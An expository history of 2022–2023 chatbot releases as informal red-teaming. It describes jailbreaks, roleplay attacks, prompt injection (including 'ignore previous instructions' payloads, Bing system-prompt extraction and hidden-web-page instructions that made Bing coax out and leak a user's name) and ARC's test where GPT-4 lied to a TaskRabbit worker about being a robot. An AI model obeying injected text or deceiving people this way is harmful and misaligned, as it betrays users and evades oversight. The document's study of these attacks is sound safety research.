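# Public release as informal red-teaming of chatbots, 2022–2023

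## How chatbots reached the public, and what counts as finding a flaw

Chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary written language. Between November 2022 and March 2023, the AI developer OpenAI and its partner Microsoft released a far more capable generation of them to the general public. People immediately began looking for ways to make them misbehave. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), an interview study of the people who did this, reports that exposés of failures appeared within hours of each big company's release. OpenAI had also recruited experts to attack at least one of its models before launch. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to learn its weaknesses, and the public's efforts look like an informal version of it. Judging how well this informal version worked requires comparing what the public found with what the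 recruited testers had already found. To make that comparison, we need to know something about how the chatbots worked and decide what counts as finding a flaw.

### How a chat assistant was put together

Each of these assistants was built on a large language model, a neural network that estimates which token comes next in a text. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. As Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explain in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, the model computes P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the conditional probability of each possible next token given the n tokens so far. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats these steps many times to produce an answer.

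Each reply depends partly on chance, so the same question can bring different answers. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object has not settled on one. When the player gives up, the model names an object that fits its earlier answers, and if the player asks for that reply again, it sometimes names a different object that also fits. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it listed a related weakness, that the model could claim not to know something and then answer correctly after a slight rewording (OpenAI, 2022). Someone testing a chatbot may therefore see a failure on one attempt but not on the next.

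A model of this kind continues text, so it may follow a question with another question instead of an answer, as a list of exam questions on a web page usually does. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". Their remedy became standard and is what "safety training" means in this period. It is further training, largely from human ratings of answers, that teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse some requests.

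OpenAI hired 40 contractors for the work, which had three steps. First, the contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to imitate them, using about 13,000 training prompts. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst, and OpenAI used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a second network, the reward model, to predict what a contractor would prefer. Finally, an algorithm adjusted the language model so that its answers scored well with the reward model. The contractors preferred the result, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 even when the new model was a hundred times smaller. InstructGPT still made up information 21% of the time on tasks where the answer should have used only the supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same procedure, but added dialogues in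 which human trainers wrote both sides.

Safety training changes which continuations are likely, but it does not appear to remove much of what the model learned before. When it later announced GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that a model's capabilities seem to come mainly from the original training on text, while control over its behavior comes from the training that follows. A refusal is therefore a very probable answer to some requests, and rewording a request may make it less probable. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that exploits this to get the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI also added a separate filter to ChatGPT to warn about or block some kinds of content, and said at launch that it expected the filter to miss some unsafe content and flag some acceptable content.

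A developer then fits the general-purpose model to a product with a system prompt, hidden instructions that come before the user's words. Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, a guide for programmers who build on OpenAI's models, suggests including a brief description of the assistant, personality traits, rules, and any reference material the model will need. In one example, the system prompt for a tax helper instructs the model to answer only questions about taxes, and lets it say that it is unsure and refer people to the American tax authority's website.

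The system prompt reaches the model by the same route as all other text. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT's model to outside programmers, it described the input as a series of labeled messages, but OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* adds that the software still turns them into a single sequence of tokens. Special markers in the sequence show where each message starts and whether it came from the developer, the user or the assistant. Through OpenAI's training on these markers, the model learned to give the developer's messages some extra weight, but nothing enforces this. Microsoft's guide advises programmers to stop users from typing the markers, presumably because a user who could do so might pass off their own text as the developer's.

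The single sequence also causes prompt injection, in which a model follows text as an instruction when the application meant to handle it as data. The user may type this text, or the model may read it in a web page or document. The second case is called indirect prompt injection, and the person who wrote the instruction may not be part of the conversation.

Finally, the model keeps no memory of the conversation between turns. Each time the user sends a message, the software reassembles the whole text (the system prompt, the earlier messages from both sides, the new message and a cue that the assistant speaks next), and the model continues it. The text grows with each exchange until it reaches a limit. For the version of ChatGPT's model offered to programmers in early 2023, the limit was 4,096 tokens, including both prompt and answer. According to Microsoft's guide, the simplest way to stay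 under the limit is to drop the oldest messages.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that the opening prompt can only sketch a character in a few lines, and that the conversation adds to the sketch and may overwrite it. A user can therefore lead the model, "deliberately or unwittingly", into a role that its designers never intended. Their example is Microsoft's Bing, whose erratic "Sydney" persona made the news in February 2023. They offer a way of thinking about chatbots and ran no experiment to test it, but the point follows fairly directly from how chatbots work, since whatever the model has already written in a conversation becomes part of the text it continues.

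### The releases, 2022 to 2023

For most of 2022, the public used these models through products that other companies had built on them. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and its successors through an API, a connection that lets one program send text to another and get an answer back. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in March 2022 that language models were being used in hundreds of applications. Chat was a minor use. In a sample of prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI's models, contractors labelled 8.4% as chat and 45.6% as requests to generate text.

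OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anyone with an account could use it for free, as The Decoder reported at the time in *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. OpenAI described the release as a research preview and said it hoped for feedback "on issues that we are not already aware of".

Bing's chat mode followed on 7 February 2023. Microsoft (2023) announced a limited preview with a waiting list that anybody could join, promised to extend it to millions of people in the coming weeks, and spoke of putting the product into the real world to get "critical feedback". The waiting list delayed access but did not select users for skill at finding faults, so this was an open release much like ChatGPT's. Unlike ChatGPT, which could not look anything up, Bing searched the web to compose its answers, and a sidebar in Microsoft's browser could summarise whatever page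 the user had open, so text written by strangers could now enter the model's input.

In early March OpenAI announced that it was selling access to the model behind ChatGPT. Snapchat, a messaging service with 750 million monthly users, had just used the model to build a chatbot for its paying subscribers. OpenAI said in the same announcement that it no longer reviewed customers' applications before they launched, because its automated monitoring had improved.

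GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, first to paying ChatGPT subscribers, according to Capelouto (2023), in *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*; programmers had to join a waiting list. Microsoft confirmed that afternoon, according to GeekWire, that Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4 all along, as many had assumed. Members of the public had therefore been using a version of the model for five weeks before OpenAI announced it. OpenAI said that it had spent six months adjusting GPT-4 with lessons from its adversarial testing programme and from ChatGPT, which the public had already been using for months. Both facts make it harder to cleanly compare the periods before and after launch than the dates suggest.

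### Was it red-teaming?

The term "red-teaming" comes from war games, in which a red team plays the enemy and a blue team defends. Computer security borrowed it for staged attacks on an organisation's own systems, and machine learning adopted it from security. Inie and colleagues, who trace this history, find that definitions in security differ but agree that red-teaming needs a target goal and cannot be open-ended. Formal red-teaming of a chatbot resembles these earlier exercises in that a developer organises or commissions it, with chosen testers, a scope and a way to report results. For example, OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts from fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security to test GPT-4, and their findings informed changes to the model.

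Public use of ChatGPT had none of this structure. Nobody set a scope or assigned testers, and users had no duty to report what they found. Many presumably just wanted help with an essay or some code. OpenAI encouraged users to send feedback through the interface and ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits. Its launch post asked in particular for harmful outputs that could arise in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions", which is nearly the opposite of a red team's brief, although it also invited reports of novel risks.

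The label "red-teaming" is open to dispute because definitions of it differ. Inie and colleagues apply it to both hobbyists and professionals, and the definition they derive from their interviews emphasises curiosity and the absence of malice. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, a post that draws on the same study, ends by defining it more strictly as "systematically testing" models and the systems around them to identify vulnerabilities and threatening behaviours. Very little of the public testing in ChatGPT's first weeks was systematic. But the hobbyists were doing work that the companies needed. Inie and colleagues point out that formal red teams for language models barely existed when they did their interviews, and that developers themselves turned to the collections of jailbreaks that a few prolific users had put online.

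The people who set out to break chatbots had the purpose of a red team but not its organisation. Users who stumbled on a failure while doing something else had neither, however useful their reports. Organisation matters most when no failures are reported. If a team with a written scope reports none in some area, readers know that somebody looked there. If the public reports none, nobody may have tried, or somebody may have found a failure and not reported it.

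### Counting what people found

A count of flaws could be a count of failure categories, techniques or instances, and Microsoft's tax helper illustrates the difference. Suppose a firm puts the helper on its website, and a customer discovers that it will write her a cake recipe if she presents the request as part of a tax question. The failure category, or distinct kind of problem, is that a user's words can override the developer's instructions. Disguising the request is a technique for causing it. If a friend uses the same disguise to get a limerick, that is one more instance, and the firm learns little from it. If another customer gets a recipe by claiming to be the site's administrator, he has found a new technique within the same category. But a customer who notices that the helper invents filing deadlines has found a new category. His question was about tax and contained no trick, and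 completely fixing the recipe problem would not stop the helper from inventing deadlines.

The borders between these levels are partly a matter of taste. NVIDIA's post describes techniques that account for only two or three separate inputs, and inputs that combine several techniques. NVIDIA also offers a free testing tool that sorts vulnerabilities into more than 120 categories. Someone who divides the field that finely will credit the public with finding many more new categories than someone who puts every jailbreak in one. A single instance is still useful because, as NVIDIA argues, it shows that the failure can happen. A screenshot doesn't show how often the failure happens, because it leaves out the attempts that didn't produce it.

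"Finding" a flaw also covers four events that may involve different people: triggering the failure, recognising it, reporting it and acting on the report. Suppose the tax helper gives a customer the wrong deadline. She has triggered the failure, but she won't recognise it unless she happens to know the right date, and hundreds of customers could trigger the same failure in a week without anyone noticing. If she does recognise it, she may not report it to the firm, and the firm may not act if she does.

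Experts had the clearest advantage in recognizing flaws. OpenAI said its recruits let it test high-risk areas "which require expertise to evaluate". A chemist, unlike most people, can tell whether a model's instructions for making a dangerous compound would work. In that case OpenAI's own account covers all four events, since the company then collected extra training data so that GPT-4 would refuse such requests more reliably. The public record is less complete. *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* (2022), a blog post in the AI Incident Database, records that users broke ChatGPT's safeguards in under a day and posted their findings publicly. It also reports that one method had apparently stopped working within the week, though the writer, as an outsider, could only infer a fix.

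OpenAI had said in its launch post that ChatGPT would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions". The users who demonstrated this the next day showed specific techniques and examples, some perhaps new to OpenAI, of a problem the company had already disclosed. Even a quick fix would therefore not prove that OpenAI had learned of a new kind of problem.

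## Developers' records: what testing before launch found

To judge whether users found anything new, we need to know what developers had already found. The most detailed published record comes from Anthropic, an AI developer that had no public chatbot in 2022. Developers published the least about their testing of ChatGPT and Bing, whose safeguards the public later broke.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

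Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States to attack its chat models. It hired most of them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and did not know what expertise they had. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes the procedure. A worker picked a topic, wrote a short description of the planned attack, then talked to the model, usually for one to four turns. The instructions asked workers to "make the AI behave badly" and left the method mostly to them. After each message, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, and the crowdworkers cost Anthropic at least $60,000 in all.

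The workers attacked four kinds of model without knowing which kind they had been given. The plain model had one sample conversation to show it how to chat, while the prompted model had 14 samples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. For the other two, Anthropic used the workers' choices between replies to train a preference model, a network that scores how harmful a reply is. The rejection-sampling model generated 16 replies each time, and the worker saw the two that scored as least harmful. The last model had been trained for safety, with the preference model's scores used as the reward. Anthropic built each kind in three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

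The preference model's scores indicated that the safety-trained models became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other kinds stayed about the same. Rejection sampling gave the best protection overall, but Ganguli and colleagues thought this was largely because it produced evasive answers. The 14 sample conversations gave no clear protection, which surprised the researchers because the method had done well in their earlier tests with fixed prompts. They suggest the results may have differed because fixed prompts are less hostile than a person who can adapt during a conversation.

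The good grades of the models with safety training were to be expected, because Anthropic had trained them to score well with the same preference model that graded them. When the workers rated their own success, larger models were not clearly harder to attack. Those ratings are rough. Workers considered about 35% of their attacks successful, but when three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations again, agreement among the raters was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the rating scale to success or failure.

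The reviewers also labelled the sample by topic. Workers most often tried to elicit discrimination, hate speech, incitement to violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying and cheating. They were relatively successful with lying and cheating, perhaps because those requests were subtler. In the full dataset, the researchers found 916 attempts to extract personal information. Some of the addresses the models supplied were invented. Reviewers often chose the label "Other", which suggests that a fixed list of harms would have missed some of what the workers tried.

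Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks, but many of them repeated techniques it had already seen. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks. Some workers reused a template, asking for an insult aimed at one group after another and changing the first letter each time. Payment by the task rewarded this repetition.

The testing also had gaps. Anthropic had trained the models partly on computer code, yet the researchers saw no attack that asked for harmful code. Workers did ask for instructions for making bombs and methamphetamine, but nobody knew whether those workers could tell a good answer from a bad one. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that specialist organisations could test such areas.

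While attacking the models informally, Anthropic's own staff found a successful kind of attack that does not appear in the released dataset. This is the dataset's most important gap for comparison with public testing. In a "roleplay attack", as the staff called it, the tester asks the model to play a malevolent character, and the safety-trained model, which has also learned to be helpful, writes what the character would write. In their example, the model imitated 4chan, an anonymous message board, and produced the kind of offensive text found there. The researchers said they would document other failures of this sort in future work.

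A developer had thus described persona jailbreaks in public before ChatGPT was released, though none of the 324 paid testers had supplied an example that reached the dataset. The study's design may explain part of this. Only about 7,900 attacks, a fifth of the total, targeted safety-trained models. Workers testing the other models could often get harmful text more directly, so they had less reason to disguise their requests. Staff also knew the models well and did not have to finish a set of five conversations to get paid. Ganguli and colleagues don't say how many staff took part or how long they spent, so the staff's success rate can't be calculated. Still, the staff's success suggests that informal probing could find a category of attack that a large organised effort had missed, even inside one company.

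OpenAI cited Anthropic's study in its GPT-4 documentation in March 2023, but that doesn't show whether the people preparing ChatGPT had read the study by autumn 2022.

### GPT-4's expert testers

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it that month. The *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report OpenAI published with the model, lists their fields, which included chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, fairness, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI chose the fields based partly on problems already seen in language models and partly on growing user interest. The experts first tested an early version with few protections. OpenAI then added protections and had the model tested again, over several rounds.

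Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the testers for *OpenAI's red team*, a Financial Times report. Each had spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and most earned about $100 an hour. Many thought OpenAI had been rigorous. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, was surprised by how detailed the model's help was when she explored a cyberattack on military systems. She and other security testers saw the answers become considerably safer over the testing period.

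To study whether GPT-4 could help people research weapons, testers put the same questions to it and to conventional search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without a loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the model would most help people without scientific training, since it could find obscure public information and explain it. The testers also found that many answers were too vague to use and that longer answers were more likely to contain errors. In cybersecurity, the model could explain flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. When testers supplied background on the target, it wrote effective phishing messages, which trick people into giving up information.

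One tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature, modifying molecules and checking whether suppliers sold them. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the system found alternative chemicals that were for sale. OpenAI noted that somebody could repeat the process with a dangerous compound. The tester was probably Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor who told Murgia about a similar set-up.

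The two accounts of the chemistry don't fully agree. Murgia writes that White used GPT-4 to suggest an entirely new nerve agent, and that the system then found somewhere to make it. According to OpenAI, the model readily altered known compounds, including harmful ones, but testers could not get it to "engineer new biochemical substances". The difference may be one of wording, since proposing a compound is much easier than designing one that works. Neither Murgia nor OpenAI reports that anyone made or tested White's compound. Outsiders can't tell how serious the finding was without the transcripts.

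Other testers looked at how the model treated different people. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, used prompts in English and Farsi. She told Murgia that the model invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi, and that even later versions showed stereotypes about marginalised groups. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African on the team, also got prejudiced answers. The model did better in a test by Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language at Carnegie Mellon University. He tried to get it to recommend conversion therapy, a practice that claims to change people's sexual orientation, and it resisted even when he posed as a religious person from the American South.

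OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, which tested whether the model could act autonomously. ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down. It connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC then tested the model on individual tasks that this might involve, such as phishing a particular person, installing a language model on a new server and hiring people online for small jobs.

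In one trial, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason in writing, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. ARC still found the model ineffective at the overall task of surviving and spreading by itself.

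That conclusion applied only to the versions ARC tested. ARC could not give the model extra training for the task, and it never had the version that OpenAI released. The released model could handle longer texts and was sometimes better at solving problems. Weaknesses in both areas had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final model after giving it that extra training.

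OpenAI described the wider expert testing as very useful but "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". Most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI thought its recruitment probably favoured risks that already worried academics and AI companies. (For GPT-4o, released in 2024, OpenAI reported more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages.) Heather Frase, who tested whether GPT-4 could aid crimes, gave Murgia another reason to keep looking for risks after launch. She said that systems behave differently in real use and that the risks would grow as more people used GPT-4.

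OpenAI picked its published examples to illustrate particular dangers, and built separate automated tests to measure how often the model failed. In those tests, GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had aimed the tests at areas it had already judged risky or was trying to fix, so they could measure progress on known problems but were much less likely to reveal problems that nobody had thought to include.

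### The thinner records for ChatGPT and Bing

OpenAI's experts were already testing GPT-4 when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The weaker model reached the public first, and OpenAI published far less about how it had tested that model than about its testing of GPT-4. In the launch post, OpenAI said that experience with earlier products had shaped the safety measures, but it did not report who tested the model, for how long, or what attacks they tried.

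About two weeks before the end of November, OpenAI decided to launch on the last day of the month. One member of the team later told The Verge (2024) that much of the system was ready by then but its security vulnerabilities were untested, so the team spent much of the remaining time on red-teaming. A weaker source, growthyweb's blog post *The Real Story Behind ChatGPT* (2024), retells how OpenAI built the product. It mentions that tests by internal teams and unnamed outside groups found unwanted outputs similar to those of GPT-3.5. If that is right, the tests may have reassured OpenAI because the problems were familiar. The post doesn't list them, so we can't check whether they included the jailbreaks that users posted a day after launch.

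OpenAI doesn't seem to have expected the launch to be a major event. The day before, it showed ChatGPT to the press as a small step beyond InstructGPT, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023). A press account that Willison (2023) quotes on his blog says the launch was so quiet that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice it. Those employees were not directly involved in the launch, so their missing it doesn't prove the testing was careless. But OpenAI had less reason to prepare for millions of people trying to break ChatGPT if it thought it was releasing a modest update.

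The work after launch is better documented. By early March 2023, OpenAI had updated ChatGPT several times and was using adversarial training against jailbreaks, according to MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023). In this method, one chatbot attacks another, and the attacks can help train the second to resist.

Microsoft had more experience of public failure, having shut down Tay, an earlier Twitter chatbot, within 16 hours because of its offensive posts. Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI work at the company, told CTech that Tay had been a very important learning experience. In an April 2023 paper on the new Bing, Microsoft (2023) wrote that it had worked with GPT-4 for months before the model's public release in March. It described this work as developing capabilities and techniques for combining the model with search, which is broader than trying to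 make the model fail.

Microsoft had also spent more than a year testing a chat feature code-named Sydney, which was based on earlier models. A spokesperson said that lessons from it had helped with the new Bing. Yet The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) reports that some people were already receiving replies before the February preview that resembled the hostile ones journalists later received. These replies do not show whether Microsoft's testers had recognised the behaviour as a serious problem.

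Microsoft later presented Bing as an example of extensive red-teaming. In *Microsoft explains how it's red teaming GPT-4 and other AI models*, The Decoder found this odd, given Bing's abusive replies and the limits Microsoft had to impose soon after launch. It added that OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft against releasing Bing too early. The poor launch is some evidence against the testing, but it has several possible explanations. Microsoft's testers may have concentrated on other harms, or kept their conversations too short to bring out this behaviour. They may also have found the problem and failed to persuade the company to wait. A dated list of their findings would help to distinguish these possibilities.

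### How publication and public use shape the records

Companies have reasons to keep such lists private. Ganguli and colleagues write that most organisations that do red-teaming have "strong counter-incentives to share their findings". They listed the risk that people would publicise the nastiest examples in their own dataset and bring Anthropic bad press. They released the data anyway, along with the instructions they had given workers. OpenAI published selected examples and summaries of its experts' work.

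If a company reports an embarrassing failure, we can be fairly confident that somebody there knew about it, but a failure may go unreported because testers missed it or because the company left it out. The choice of examples can also make the finished product look better. Many examples in the GPT-4 card pair a harmful answer from the early version with a refusal from the released version, so they show problems for which OpenAI had at least a partial remedy. OpenAI also included two jailbreaks that still worked on the released model, and wrote that one of them, which used a hostile system prompt, was among the most effective methods then known.

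The other jailbreak asked the model for two answers to each question, an ordinary one and one from a character who would do the opposite. The prompt mentions ChatGPT by name, which suggests that somebody wrote it for ChatGPT, possibly a member of the public, although OpenAI does not credit anyone. Its appearance in the GPT-4 card shows that OpenAI knew about the technique in March 2023, but not that a hired expert discovered it.

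OpenAI also used data from the public to train GPT-4. It collected false answers that ChatGPT users had flagged and used them to help train GPT-4's reward model. Most of the prompts for one important part of GPT-4's refusal training came from users of OpenAI's products, with their consent. OpenAI added prompts from its red team and other sources. OpenAI also said data from earlier use had made the model less vulnerable to jailbreaks. The GPT-4 System Card does not separate the experts' contributions from those of users.

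OpenAI must have revised the GPT-4 system card after March 2023, the date it carries. The copy on OpenAI's website thanks Shane Jones, a software engineer, for publicly identifying a way to get around refusals with Morse code. That failure involved DALL·E 3, an image generator that OpenAI released months after GPT-4. The card is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI knew before ChatGPT's launch. Anthropic's 2022 paper and the limitations in OpenAI's launch post are better evidence of what developers knew by then.

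## Case reports: prompt injection

Prompt injection became widely known in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT came out. The model involved was GPT-3, which the public could try in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models.

### One stream of text

Around 11 September, the data scientist Riley Goodside posted several examples of prompt injection on Twitter. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) discussed them the next day. In the simplest example, Goodside prompted GPT-3 to translate a text from English into French. The text was an instruction to ignore the directions above it and give a certain silly phrase as the translation. GPT-3 responded with that phrase.

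Any translation service built on GPT-3 in the usual way would have been vulnerable to prompt injection. The programmer wrote a fixed request for a French translation, and the software added whatever the customer typed and sent the combined text to the model. If the customer typed an instruction instead of ordinary text, the model received two conflicting instructions. A human translator would have known to translate the customer's instruction rather than follow it, because she would have known who wrote it. GPT-3 received both as one text, with nothing to mark the programmer's words as having more authority than the customer's.

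Goodside then tried to protect the translator by adding a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model, and that it must ignore them. GPT-3 still gave the silly phrase. The warning was only more text in the same prompt, so the model could disregard it too.

Willison named the problem after SQL injection, a well-known attack on websites that use SQL, a language for giving commands to databases. If a programmer builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types as a username, a visitor who types SQL can make the database delete its records. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Willison wanted OpenAI to offer something similar, but Niel Thiart pointed out to him that one of its models already had separate fields for instructions and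 input. Injections in the input field still worked. By April 2023, Willison thought such a separation would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

Other defences also failed. Goodside suggested a fixed format with the customer's text in quotation marks, but Brian Mastenbrook got around it with input that looked like a finished translation followed by a new request. Some people proposed using a second prompt to detect attacks, but Marco Buono showed that an attacker could also tell the detector to report nothing, and it complied. On 16 September, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

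### The remoteli.io bot

Remoteli.io, a website that lists remote jobs, ran a GPT-3 bot on Twitter that replied positively to tweets about remote work. On 15 September, users began sending it tweets that mentioned remote work and then told it to ignore its directions and do something else. They got it to claim responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster, according to Gizmodo's *Users Exploit a Twitter Remote Work Bot to Claim Responsibility*. When a user asked for a credible threat against the president, the bot replied that it would overthrow him "if he does not support remote work". The model had evidently blended the new instruction with its original one.

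One user got a GPT-3 bot on Twitter to describe its instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work and to write as "we". Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) reports that hundreds of people tried the trick and the bot soon shut down.

Most of those hundreds of tweets repeated what Goodside had already shown, but they did establish that the attack worked on a product in use and took no programming skill. Willison told Ars Technica he would be very surprised if any GPT-3 bot was safe from it. He also thought the damage would often be slight. If only the attacker sees the output, the worst likely result is an embarrassing screenshot.

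### Preamble's earlier report

Others had described the problem before Goodside brought it to wide attention. Branch, Cefalu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*, reported that they could change how GPT-3 classified an item by adding a sentence that told the model to ignore its instructions and give a different answer. Most of the team worked at Preamble, an AI safety start-up. They submitted the paper on 5 September, about a week before Goodside's posts.

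The paper's evidence on GPT-3 is thin, consisting of one screenshot in which the model preferred the attacker's answer to the right one by nearly 14%. The team also tried 40 injections on each of several smaller models and reported success rates of 42.5% for BERT and 67.5% for two related models. But these models fill in a missing word and aren't trained to follow instructions, so they may just have copied a word from the injected sentence.

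On 22 September 2022, Preamble stated in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* that it had privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May and that OpenAI had confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble said it sent more examples the next day and ideas for reducing the risk on 19 May. Jon Cefalu of Preamble repeated the claim in a 2022 comment on the computer security blog Schneier on Security, calling himself the researcher who "first discovered this issue".

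Preamble's claim to have reported the flaw early is credible. Branch and colleagues mentioned in their paper that they had sent OpenAI a report, before there was any public credit to compete for. They gave no date, so the evidence that it was sent in May is Preamble's own account and the emails it published. Preamble is unlikely to have invented this, because it named exact days that OpenAI could check against its own mail. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), a post for the security firm NCC Group, gives the same history but may be following Preamble's account. Cefalu's claim to have been first is much harder to check, because an employee or customer of OpenAI could have noticed the problem earlier without publishing it.

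If Preamble's dates are right, OpenAI knew about prompt injection four months before Goodside's posts, so the public did not reveal it to the company. Formal red-teaming did not reveal it either, since Preamble was an outside firm that found the flaw in the publicly available version of GPT-3. Outside access mattered in this case, but finding the flaw did not require a large number of users.

Publicity still made a difference. Goodside's examples worked in September, so the private report had not led to an effective fix. In the meantime, businesses that had built products on GPT-3 were exposed and had no way to learn of the attack from a confidential report. After Goodside's posts, they could read about it, and volunteers quickly showed that several obvious defences failed.

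### Bing's hidden instructions

In February 2023, users turned the same method on Bing. Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt, as IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* recounts. He told it to ignore its previous instructions and asked what was written at the beginning of the document above. The text above his message was the system prompt. Liu and others also learned from these instructions that the assistant had the code name Sydney. (Bing was later hostile to some of the people who had published them.)

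A language model can easily invent a system prompt, so an extracted prompt needs checking. Willison had shown in September that injection could make GPT-3 repeat its prompt, and he could verify the result because he had written that prompt himself. Liu could not check his result this way, but similar results from several people made invention less likely. Microsoft later acknowledged having tested a chat feature code-named Sydney, which supports the name but not necessarily every line of the published text.

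Liu's extraction applied a known technique to a much more prominent product. It embarrassed Microsoft but didn't expose anyone's private data. Bing's ability to read web pages created a more serious risk.

### Instructions hidden in web pages

In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues named indirect prompt injection and tested it on several systems. They were security researchers, mostly at German universities and institutes. They first posted the paper in February 2023 and later extended it to cover GPT-4, so some of the results date from after Bing's first weeks.

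The researchers had anticipated the danger and started work before Bing's chat mode existed. They guessed at what future products would do and built mock assistants on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching the web, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and storing notes. The mock tools returned prepared content and could not reach real websites or mailboxes. Bing's release let the researchers test whether a real product was vulnerable.

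Researchers tested Bing by writing instructions into an HTML comment, a part of a web page's code that browsers don't display, and opening the page in Microsoft's browser with the Bing sidebar switched on. The model read the hidden instructions along with the rest of the page, which would look ordinary to the user.

In one test, hidden text instructed Bing to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing answered, then asked whether the user had plans and what work they did. When the user claimed to be a journalist, Bing asked whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an exclusive online community, with the name spelled backwards in the web address. Clicking the link would have sent the name to the attacker. The hidden text included the goal but did not suggest any of these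 steps.

Other hidden instructions made Bing deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, or advertise a fake gift card to get the user's password. When told to avoid The New York Times, Bing left the newspaper out of its summaries and, when the user asked why, searched for evidence that it was unreliable. In the mock email program, an incoming message made the model forward it to everyone in the address book, so the injection could spread like a computer worm. A mock assistant with a notes file saved part of an injection and followed it again in a new session when the user asked it to read its notes.

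The attack was less reliable on GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. Instructions planted in a code comment influenced its suggestions in small examples but had much less effect in larger programs.

Greshake and colleagues did not measure how often their attacks worked. They presented selected demonstrations, explaining that a success rate is hard to define when a conversation can go in many directions. They also kept their pages on their own computers to avoid harming anyone, so they did not show that Bing would pick up a planted page through an ordinary search. Their work shows that the attacks were possible, and they add that their prompts often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes.

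The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft. They called it a "grey area" whether the vulnerability was entirely new, since people already knew that prompts could steer a model. One result is a good reason to treat it as a separate failure category. Bing ended the conversation when a user typed a jailbreak, but similar text got through when it was in a web page. Microsoft's filters apparently checked users' messages but not the web text given to the model.

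### How prompt injection differs from jailbreaking

People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, but the two attacks override different people's instructions and tend to harm different people. If a customer persuades Microsoft's tax helper to explain how to make a weapon, for example, he has jailbroken it by overriding the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model. He gets what he wanted, and any victim is probably someone outside the conversation.

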